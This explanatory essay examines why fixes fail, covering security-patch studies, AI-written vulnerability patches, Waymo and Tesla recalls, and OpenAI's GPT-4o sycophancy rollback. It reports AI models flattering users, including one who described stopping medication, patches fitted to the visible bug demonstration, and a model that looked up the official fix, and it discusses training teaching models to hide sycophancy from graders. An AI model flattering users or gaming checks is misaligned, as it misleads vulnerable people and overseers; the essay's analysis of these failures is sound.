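A later change can also undo a good fix. Developers of WebKit, the software that Apple's Safari browser uses to display web pages, fixed a flaw in 2013. A change in 2016 undid the fix, and in 2022 attackers were exploiting the flaw again. A 2013 announcement that the flaw was fixed would have been true for three years and then become false without anyone noticing. A later change also undid Microsoft's fix for a Windows flaw known as PetitPotam.

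### How often patches fail

Stone started from the flaws that attackers exploited and looked back for an earlier flaw, so the figures don't show that a quarter to a half of security patches fail. Measuring how often patches fail would require starting from the patches.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers exploit 40 zero-days in a year and 16 of them, or 40%, are variants of patched flaws. That share would be the same whether companies had issued 8,000 patches, with one in 500 leading to an exploited variant, or only 160, with one in ten doing so. It also leaves out bad patches that no attacker exploited and attacks that nobody detected. Attackers may favour variants because they can reuse earlier work, which would raise the share even if patches were getting better.

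*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined a sample of fixes for bugs found after release in large operating systems, including Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial system developed over 12 years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and had affected users. Fixes for concurrency bugs, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with one another, were wrong most often, at 39%. The Therac-25 fault that depended on how fast the operator typed was a concurrency bug.

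The researchers also found that in 27% of the incorrect fixes, the developer had never worked on the affected files. This suggests that unfamiliarity is a cause, but to be sure, we would need the same figure for correct fixes. A programmer's blog post about the study, *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), puts much of the blame on deadlines and narrow attention. Developers focus on the reported bug and often don't check whether other code needs the same repair, while testers focus on proving that the fix works. According to the post, almost half of the mistakes were serious enough to cause crashes, corrupted data or security problems.

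The best figures on security patches come from Li and Paxson's *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017). They collected more than 4,000 fixes for about 3,100 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects, whose code and change histories are public. Developers should have had to change the program again if the first patch was bad, so Li and Paxson searched the histories for vulnerabilities with more than one fix.

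They found several changes for 22% of the vulnerabilities. In about a third of these cases the developers had made all the changes within 24 hours, and Li and Paxson assumed that they had simply split one repair into pieces. That left 440 vulnerabilities, or 14.2% of the total. Li and Paxson picked 50 of these at random and read through the changes:

| What the later changes were for | Vulnerabilities, out of 50 |
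| --- | --- |
| Completing a fix that had not closed the hole | 22 |
| Correcting a new error that the fix had caused | 13 |
| Both | 4 |
| Only harmless work, such as tidying or documentation | 11 |

The first patch was therefore incomplete in 26 of the 50 cases, or 52%. Applying this share to the 14.2% gives an estimate that about 7% of all security fixes fail to fully fix the flaw. By the same calculation, about 5% break something else, and about 11% have at least one of these problems. Because the sample is small, sampling error alone could put the true share of incomplete fixes anywhere from about 5% to 9%.

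The real rate is probably higher still, because Li and Paxson could find a second fix only if its description mentioned the vulnerability or the first fix, and because some recent patches may have had faults that nobody had yet noticed. When developers did follow a bad patch with a second fix, they typically took half a year.

The two studies' results are closer than their headline numbers suggest, because Yin and colleagues counted all incorrect fixes, while Li and Paxson's 7% covers only incomplete ones. It seems fair to start by guessing that between one in ten and one in four fixes to large, conventional software are faulty, though neither study included anything like a language model.

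### Repairs written by AI

AI models now write patches too, and researchers can have them repair hundreds of known flaws and test every repair the same way. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, gave three generations of Anthropic's Claude 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects. They ran each demonstration ten times on the patched program, then the project's existing tests, and finally the tests that the project's developers wrote when they originally fixed the bug. The researchers did not give the models these last tests, so they served as a held-out test, meaning one whose cases played no part in designing the fix.

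| Model | Patches that blocked the demonstration | Patches that passed the developers' tests | Share of the blocking patches that failed the developers' tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Newer models did better on both measures, but about a third of Opus 4.7's apparent successes still failed the developers' tests. The projects' existing tests were little help in spotting these patches, because about 95% of all patches passed them.

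A patch can close a security hole and still fail the developers' tests. One of the bugs was in a function of the programming language PHP that lists the values between two endpoints. The function crashed if one endpoint was a number and the other was an empty list. A cautious patch could stop the crash and pass the old tests by making the function refuse most mixtures of types. But PHP is supposed to accept a number together with a numeral written as text, so the patch would break a legitimate use and fail the developers' test, which checks for this. The 32.7% includes both patches like this and patches after which the fault can still be triggered, and the figures don't separate them.

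A second experiment shows how easily a repair can be fitted to the demonstration of a bug. For 62 of the bugs, the demonstration was a short, readable program. When Le and colleagues showed it to Sonnet 4.0, the share of patches that blocked it rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. A company that reported the 95.2% figure would seem to have nearly solved the problem, although most of the improvement was on the case the model had seen.

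The scores can also be too high for reasons unrelated to the model's skill. In one trial, a model with web access looked up the official fix and followed it, and its patch passed every check. Because the bugs are old and public, the models' training data may also include some of the official fixes.

*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) measures both whether about 320 AI-written security patches closed the hole and whether they kept the program working. Only 24.8% did both, while 51.4% did neither. Another 10.3% passed every test of the program's normal functions but left it exploitable, so about three in ten of the patches that passed those tests left the hole open. Patches for faults in how programs control permissions were especially misleading, with 35% working normally but remaining insecure.

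In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven systems that write and check code on 150 security tasks. All seven used GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. In 170 of 1,030 runs, the code passed its functional checks but contained a weakness that the researchers confirmed by hand. This isn't a general failure rate, because more than half the tasks involved writing new code rather than fixing existing code, and the researchers chose later tasks partly to find more kinds of failure.

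The most common type, with 42 cases, kept the dangerous operation and changed the code around it. One program built a command from text supplied by a user and ran it. The repair limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but the program still ran the command. The tests used only harmless text, so they passed. In another 52 cases, the AI added a new weakness, such as a password written directly into the program.

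In some of the systems, a second copy of the model reviewed the first one's work, but in the confirmed cases this review did not prevent the weakness. For one task, the plan did not restrict which files a user could request, and neither did the code written from it. The reviewer approved the code after checking only that it did what the plan required. A reviewer that starts from the same incomplete diagnosis can easily miss the same fault.

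A test can also pass because of the conditions it runs in. In *Safe by Accident*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) had ten models write code for everyday jobs, such as refunding an order, then crashed each program partway through and looked at what it left behind. By default, a common database library groups changes together and discards them all if the program crashes before they are complete. In another widely used mode, it saves each change at once, so a crash can leave a customer with the credit while the order is still marked "paid". Running the job again then pays a second refund.

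Of the database programs that survived every crash in the default mode, 54% left half-finished changes in the other mode. The library had been protecting them, much as the Therac-20's separate circuits protected its patients. Most of this code was new rather than patched, but a patch could pass its tests for the same reason. The weakness is easy to find, because the researchers only had to run the same test again with one setting changed. When they told the models what was wrong and asked for a repair, the strong models corrected nearly all the unsafe programs, including under the second setting.

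### What a thorough repair takes

Most of these failures happen because developers stop once the demonstration of the flaw no longer works. Stone recommends starting with a root-cause analysis, which means finding the underlying fault and, if possible, how it got into the program. Without this, nobody can tell whether a patch removes the fault or only blocks one route to it.

The next step is to look for variants of the flaw. Developers can search the rest of the program for the same mistake, examine the affected component more closely, and ask why their automatic tests missed the flaw. Many companies use fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of altered inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzing that starts from the original demonstration can find nearby variants. Canesse and colleagues' rewordings of harmful prompts serve a similar purpose for language models.

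Somebody should then compare the patch with the root cause. Stone suggests showing the planned patch to the person who reported the flaw, who has already found one way in and is well placed to look for another. This outside review also helps with the weakness that Bai and colleagues found in AI reviewers, because the outsider doesn't depend on the company's account of the fault.

Regression tests guard against losing a fix, as happened in WebKit. Developers keep the demonstration of the flaw and its variants as permanent tests and run them after every later change. Such a test takes little effort to run once it exists, but it protects only against the cases it contains.

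*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch can pass the demonstration, the developers' tests and fuzzing and still leave another route to the fault open. An expert who works out the root cause and reads the patch against it usually gives a more reliable answer, but there are far too many vulnerabilities for experts to examine every patch. Experts can't check a language model's fix this way because there is no short patch to read.

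A thorough fix also takes time, and users remain exposed while they wait. Stone acknowledges that companies have to balance speed against completeness. A stopgap like AECL's tape can serve until the full repair is ready. The finished patch then has to reach users. In 2022, some Android phones went so long without available patches that attackers could keep using publicly known flaws that already had fixes.

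## Waymo's school-bus recall and Tesla's Autopilot recall

In the United States, a recall is a formal notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, that vehicles have a safety defect which their maker will remedy. If the defect is in software, the cars may not need to visit a garage. Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis, owns its cars and can update the whole fleet in under two weeks without waiting for customers to install a patch. Tesla sells its cars to the public but can also update them over the internet. Both companies have carried out recalls through such updates.

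After a recall, NHTSA can open a "recall query" to find out whether the remedy worked. It has done so for Tesla's December 2023 recall, over drivers who stopped paying attention, and for Waymo's December 2025 recall, over cars that drove past stopped school buses.

### A feature for keeping out of the way

An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign while children get on and off. Other traffic, often in both directions, has to stop and wait until the children have finished.

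Waymo designed its cars to avoid obstructing certain "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's filing with the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature did not make cars pass school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. Afterwards, the software sometimes classed a car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction and moved it on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its arm out.

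The fault had probably been dormant, as Avižienis and colleagues use the term. The software ranked keeping out of a bus's way above staying stopped for it, but the ranking did no harm until the new prediction method led the software to class a waiting car as an obstruction.

According to Waymo, this fault first caused a failure on 22 September. That month, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, and on 17 October NHTSA opened an investigation based on that one report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the car coming out of a side street and stopping, then crossing in front of the bus near students who were getting off, and driving away past the stop arm on the other side. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought there had very likely been other incidents.

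Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while studying a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses. On 30 October a company safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and Waymo installed an urgent update between 5 and 17 November. The updated software no longer prioritizes keeping out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The same release contained other changes to how the cars behave around school buses, which Waymo did not describe.

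### Violations before and after the hotfix

The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses. A contractor filters the footage, and the district's police decide whether to send a vehicle's owner a citation. Austin therefore has a much better record of these failures than most cities.

On 5 November Waymo told the district that software updates were in place to resolve the problem, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 20 November the district's lawyer replied that five more violations had followed and that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". By then the district had counted 19 violations since August. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

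This letter suggests that Waymo told the district too early that the problem was resolved. It does not show that the hotfix failed, because Waymo only began installing it on 5 November and some of the five cars may not have had it yet. Waymo attributes 12 citations to the fault, and the last is dated 14 November, three days before it finished the installation.

On 24 November Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had an appropriate fix and whether it planned to file a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On 10 December Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles. They had all received the hotfix more than three weeks earlier, so the recall changed nothing in the cars. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company believed the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area" (KSAT,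 *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

In early December, Austin's school district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport head, said Waymo's cars committed another two or three violations after that. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists three violations in December and one on 12 January, and gives a total of 24 for the school year. In Atlanta, the schools' count of violations rose from six in early December to nine in January, according to Education Week (2026).

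Cars that had not yet received the hotfix can't explain the violations in December and January. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes a video from 19 December in which a car slows but does not fully stop while an adult and a child cross in front of it. From the outside, this looks much like the fault covered by the recall. Either the hotfix did not work in every situation, or something else in the system produced the same behaviour.

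The earlier violations also suggest more than one cause. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts incidents in Atlanta starting in May 2025, three months before the software release that Waymo blames. Austin's count starts in the first week of classes in August, when few cars can have had the new software. Together the two districts had recorded 25 violations by 20 November, about twice the 12 citations that Waymo attributed to the fault. Some violations may not have led to citations, so the fault could explain some of the other 13, but it would be surprising if it explained all of them. Hafezizadeh also said that some cars did not stop at all before approaching a bus, whereas Waymo said the fault affected cars that had stopped or were stopping.

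### A wrong answer from Michigan

The hotfix could not have addressed the cause of the 12 January 2026 violation. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, used video to reconstruct the violation.

Shortly before eight in the morning, a school bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to the company's remote assistance staff, who advise its cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went by before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle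 behind it followed.

The car stopped correctly and waited for the assistant's answer. It moved off after the assistant wrongly said no, not to keep out of the bus's way. The software also had weaknesses, because it needed to ask in clear daylight, with the bus's red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and then acted on a single mistaken reply. The NTSB has not explained why the assistant said no, or whether the car would have kept waiting without a reply. Its account is preliminary, and it has not yet determined the probable cause of this incident or of the others in Austin.

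Before this happened, NHTSA had asked what role remote assistance staff played and under what criteria they or the software could let a car pass a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, sent 3 December 2025).

A third possible cause is that Waymo's vehicles had trouble recognising the buses' signals. In January, Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions" and was reviewing what it had learned, but it has not publicly attributed any particular violation to this problem.

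Waymo may therefore have fixed the fault it named while its cars kept passing school buses for other reasons. The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine had the same problem in 1987, when the planned correction for the data-entry fault found in Tyler would not have prevented the overdose in Yakima.

No one outside Waymo has publicly confirmed that the fault it identified is gone. Waymo found the fault, wrote and tested the repair, and decided which citations the fault explained. Its account is detailed and plausible, and the dates fit, but most of its analysis was done before the violations in December and January.

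### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its earlier investigation and replaced it with a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date of 17 November 2025. The query is meant to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is not public and that opening a query is not a finding against Waymo.

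Most of the incidents could have come after the remedy even if it helped. The August release had been on most of the fleet for only about two months when Waymo finished installing the hotfix, while NHTSA could collect incidents for up to a year after that. By then, school districts and journalists were also looking for incidents.

Austin's school district recorded 19 violations in about three months up to 20 November, or around 1.5 a week. It recorded another five by mid-January, or about one a week excluding roughly three weeks of school holidays. The lower rate fits Waymo's statement that it had seen "material improvement", but the numbers are small, and nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars encountered in either period.

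NHTSA's majority also implies a fairly large number of later incidents. If the agency counted the 25 violations that Austin and Atlanta had recorded by 20 November, it must have found at least roughly as many after that date. The two districts had reported only about eight of those later violations by mid-January.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If the citations continued until about March, they ended some four months after the hotfix, so a later change to the software or to the remote staff's instructions may have stopped them. A violation also leads to a citation only if a camera records it and the police act on it. Because schools close for the summer, the strength of this evidence also depends on how many stopped buses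 the cars encountered. NHTSA had asked Waymo for that number for each vehicle in December 2025.

### Better than human drivers

Waymo has repeatedly answered questions about school buses by comparing its cars with human drivers. It says its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports the company's figure of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and says two outside analyses support the general claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

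The evidence on crashes is good news for pedestrians, but it does not show that the cars wait for school buses. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault that prompted the recall, so even if its cars had passed stopped buses much more often, the crash figures might not have changed. To support Peña's narrower claim about school buses, Waymo would have to compare how often its cars and human drivers pass a stopped bus when they encounter one. Its safety board reviewed human violation rates before deciding on the recall, but Peña gave no figures in his statement.

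People in Austin often break this law too. The district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles, and five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January. Assistant Chief Travis Pickford of the district's police acknowledged that Waymo's 24 violations might seem few by comparison, but said that about 98% of those who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second.

Pickford's comparison treats the fleet as a single driver. This is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because a fleet meets far more school buses than any one person does. But the cars run the same software, so a correction made after one violation should reach all of them, which is one of the main advantages claimed for driverless cars.

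Waymo's claim that its cars are better than human drivers is about how often they fail. In the recall report, Waymo claimed that it had corrected one particular fault. Both claims could be true and Waymo could still be unable to give the district what it wanted, a guarantee that the cars would obey the law.

### Tesla's remedy for inattentive drivers

Tesla's Autopilot automatically adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead and steers to keep the car in its lane. The driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports on 956 crashes that the agency examined. It set aside about half, for example for lack of information or because another vehicle was at fault. The remaining 467 included at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role. The agency concluded that Autopilot inspired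 confidence by doing so much of the driving but did too little to keep drivers attentive.

There was no single faulty instruction for Tesla to correct. The defect lay in the mismatch between what the system did and how well it kept the driver involved, so a remedy had to change how people behaved. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, though it disagreed with the agency's findings, as Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reports. A letter from the regulator to the company, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), lists the five parts of the remedy:

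- an optional way to switch on Autopilot with one pull of the control instead of two
- stricter checks on the driver's attention near traffic lights and similar controls away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in two of the models

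The single-pull setting was meant for drivers who accidentally cancelled the automatic steering by nudging the wheel and might not notice, because cruise control kept the car at the same speed. With the setting on, the same nudge cancels both, and the car slows enough for the driver to notice. But Tesla did not make this the default in cars that received the update. Owners had to find the setting in a menu, and they could switch it off again, even while driving. Cars whose owners left the setting alone kept the old behaviour, but the recall figures still included them as remedied.

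In April 2024, four months after the recall, NHTSA opened its query. It had found 20 crashes in cars with the remedy installed, spread over all three types from its earlier investigation:

| Type of crash | Earlier investigation | Cars with the remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Driver accidentally cancelled the steering | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Car lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |

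The proportions are almost identical. If many drivers had used the single pull and it had worked well, the share of crashes from accidentally cancelled steering should have fallen. The similarity is only weak evidence against the remedy, because with 20 crashes a difference of one or two would change the percentages noticeably. A remedy that reduced all three types equally would also leave the proportions unchanged. To tell whether crashes became rarer, NHTSA needs to know how far people drove with Autopilot on, and it asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy.

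The agency also tested cars at its own research centre. With the camera that watches the driver covered, the agency could not identify a difference between the old and new software in how the sequence of warnings began. Associated Press (2024) reported more broadly that the agency failed to find any difference in the warnings, but the new software might do better with the camera uncovered. The result still matters because a driver who wants to avoid the warnings can cover the camera.

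Tesla had also changed part of the remedy after releasing it, by adjusting the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that follows activation. Test results for the December software might therefore not apply to the cars a few months later. Tesla had released two further updates outside the recall, one to reduce crashes on wet roads and one to address crashes in turning lanes. NHTSA wanted to know why the recall did not include them, because it had already raised both problems with Tesla.

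Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thought Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy", according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. The optional setting partly supports this view, but not all five changes were optional, and the regulator has not published a verdict on them. As of early December 2026, the query still appears to be open, more than two and a half years after it began.

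Tesla has meanwhile installed the software remedy in 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how well the remedy works.

NHTSA may not settle the matter even if it closes the query. In April 2026 the agency closed a different investigation, into a feature that lets Tesla owners move their parked cars by phone. Tesla had released several software fixes, and the incidents were rare and minor. But the agency said that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

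### Restricting where the cars drive

In its letter of 20 November 2025, the Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company considered its recent software fixes sufficient. The restriction would have been expensive, since it covered more than eight hours a day, including rush hours. It would also have protected students during those hours from every cause of the failure, including any that nobody had found yet.

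Waymo handled a flooding problem differently. On 20 April 2026, one of its unoccupied cars detected water on a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It slowed down but still drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather information and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood. In its May recall filing, Waymo called these restrictions an interim remedy and said it was still developing the final one.

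Such a restriction works only if its trigger can be recognised in advance, and it is hard to predict exactly which roads will flood. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This suggests the April limits were too narrow. A restriction based on school hours would have been much easier to enforce.

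Freeways are also easy to define, and Waymo restricted driving on them twice that spring. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved how its operation handled planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could identify and address the root causes. It first filed the recall on 17 June, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and promised to describe the remedy once it had deployed one.

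Waymo's diagnosis resembled the one for the school buses, in that a reasonable aim had overridden a more important one. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, but it also sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Nothing public shows that the faults in the two recalls share any code, but Stone's advice to search for the same mistake elsewhere in a program would still apply.

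The remedy changed the priorities, improved recognition of construction zones and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June, according to the updated report NHTSA received on 2 July.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a freeway in the city. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones. Nobody was hurt in the construction zone incidents. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

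The spring restrictions worked while they lasted, because a car that stays off the freeway can't enter a freeway construction zone. But to lift them, Waymo had to judge that its remedy worked, and the November incidents suggest that the remedy was incomplete or that another cause remained. On 19 November Waymo filed a further recall over closed freeway lanes, again without a finished remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had decided for itself in June when to resume, but in California it now has to show the state that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they may return to the freeways without a driver.

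## ChatGPT's flattery: the April 2025 rollback and what followed

Waymo and Tesla had to write new software to fix their cars. In April 2025 OpenAI could act faster by restoring the version of ChatGPT it had replaced a few days earlier. The newer version, an update to the GPT-4o model, was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies users reported. ChatGPT praised a business idea for selling literal "shit on a stick". When another user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

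### How the update passed its checks

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the mistake. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since the model's launch. For each update, engineers often try many small training changes separately, combine them into one model, and then test it.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each reply on several criteria, such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes involving fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

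For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 2 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes gives the flattering reply 1 extra point (these numbers are invented). With only one of the changes, the honest reply still scores a point higher, so a test of that change finds nothing wrong. With all three, the flattering reply scores a point higher, and training makes the model flatter people more. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its article reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

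The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual checks. It generally scored well on fixed sets of test questions, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares the results. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. The company later said "this was the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) considers the biggest error to be that OpenAI trusted its metrics over its testers.

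Those metrics were especially unreliable for this fault, because people tend to enjoy flattery. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments in which people who received sycophantic advice about personal conflicts were more convinced that they were in the right, and more likely to say they would use the model again. An A/B test that measures whether users like a model will therefore tend to favor a sycophantic one. OpenAI had also used user approval to train the model, so the A/B test was hardly an independent check on that training.

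### A new instruction and a rollback

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed ChatGPT's system prompt (its standing instructions). On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, and the full rollback took about 24 hours.

*OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports the wording of ChatGPT's instructions before and after the change, which a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted. The old instructions told the model to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". The new ones told it to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended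 effects. The flattery may therefore have come partly from the instructions and partly from the weights. OpenAI changed both within three days, which was sensible in an emergency but left outsiders unable to tell how much each had contributed.

OpenAI also promised to change how it approves updates. It would treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

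OpenAI warns in the same article that its tests "won't catch everything." It expects real-world use to help reveal subtle problems the tests miss, such as a change in tone, so some users will encounter the next such fault before the company knows about it.

### What the rollback established

OpenAI's first announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that users now had "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had posted that the update was "100% rolled back for free users", Fortune reported. These claims are easy to believe, because a company can check which version it is running. A rollback also doesn't require knowing which of the April changes made the model more sycophantic, because the old weights contain none of them.

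But the rollback does not show that the earlier version was free of sycophancy. OpenAI had trained that version in much the same way, and its staff had begun discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o before the April update. In its announcement, the company said it was still testing new fixes. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford University, told Goldman that fully addressing sycophancy would probably require substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

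Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, ran his own sycophancy tests on ChatGPT after the rollback and did not conclude that it was fixed. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), he argues that the lack of a sycophancy test before launch was only part of the problem, and asks what such a test would have shown. The article's subtitle, as listed in Gwern's *‘GPT-4 nonfiction’ directory*, calls his results "extremely weird" and adds that "We're a long way from making AI behave."

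At the end of July, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had neither published technical details of its corrective actions nor arranged for independent verification. The following week OpenAI released its next main model, GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provides some evidence about the previous model and adds that the company had also adjusted the system prompt of the GPT-4o version that stayed in use, so users had not got exactly the earlier product back.

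In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-4o was still giving three to four times as many sycophantic replies as GPT-5 about three months after the rollback. The latest GPT-4o may have differed from the version restored in April, but it was the one people were using after the announced fix.

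### Training against a sycophancy score

OpenAI tried to train sycophancy out of GPT-5. It scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, then used those scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of messages that could provoke sycophantic replies, OpenAI reported scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's fast version and 0.040 for its slower reasoning version, where lower is better.

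The system card does not say whether the test messages were separate from the training conversations, or whether the same grader scored both. If it was the same grader, the model had been trained to score well with it, even where the grader was wrong. Suppose the grader penalized gushing praise but not quiet agreement with a bad plan. Training could then remove the praise and leave the agreement, and the score would still improve. Adler had described this danger to Goldman before the rollback, saying that a company that tells a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

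Changing only a chatbot's tone might do little good, because one that calmly assures someone they have nothing to apologise for can apparently do as much harm as one that gushes. Cinoo Lee, who worked on the experiments on personal conflicts, told reporters that her team had varied the tone while keeping the content the same, and that tone did not affect the results (Fortune (2026)).

The A/B figures are stronger evidence than the scores on the fixed test because they come from a random sample of replies in new conversations. They still depend on how OpenAI defines and detects sycophancy. The company also reported only the percentage decreases, not how common sycophancy had been beforehand.

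In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) checked the improvement from outside OpenAI. They used 14 opening messages about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, grandiose beliefs and homemade physics. Kimi K2, another company's model, wrote the user's messages for 20 turns. Research assistants copied these by hand into ChatGPT's website, because most people use the system there, and graded every reply.

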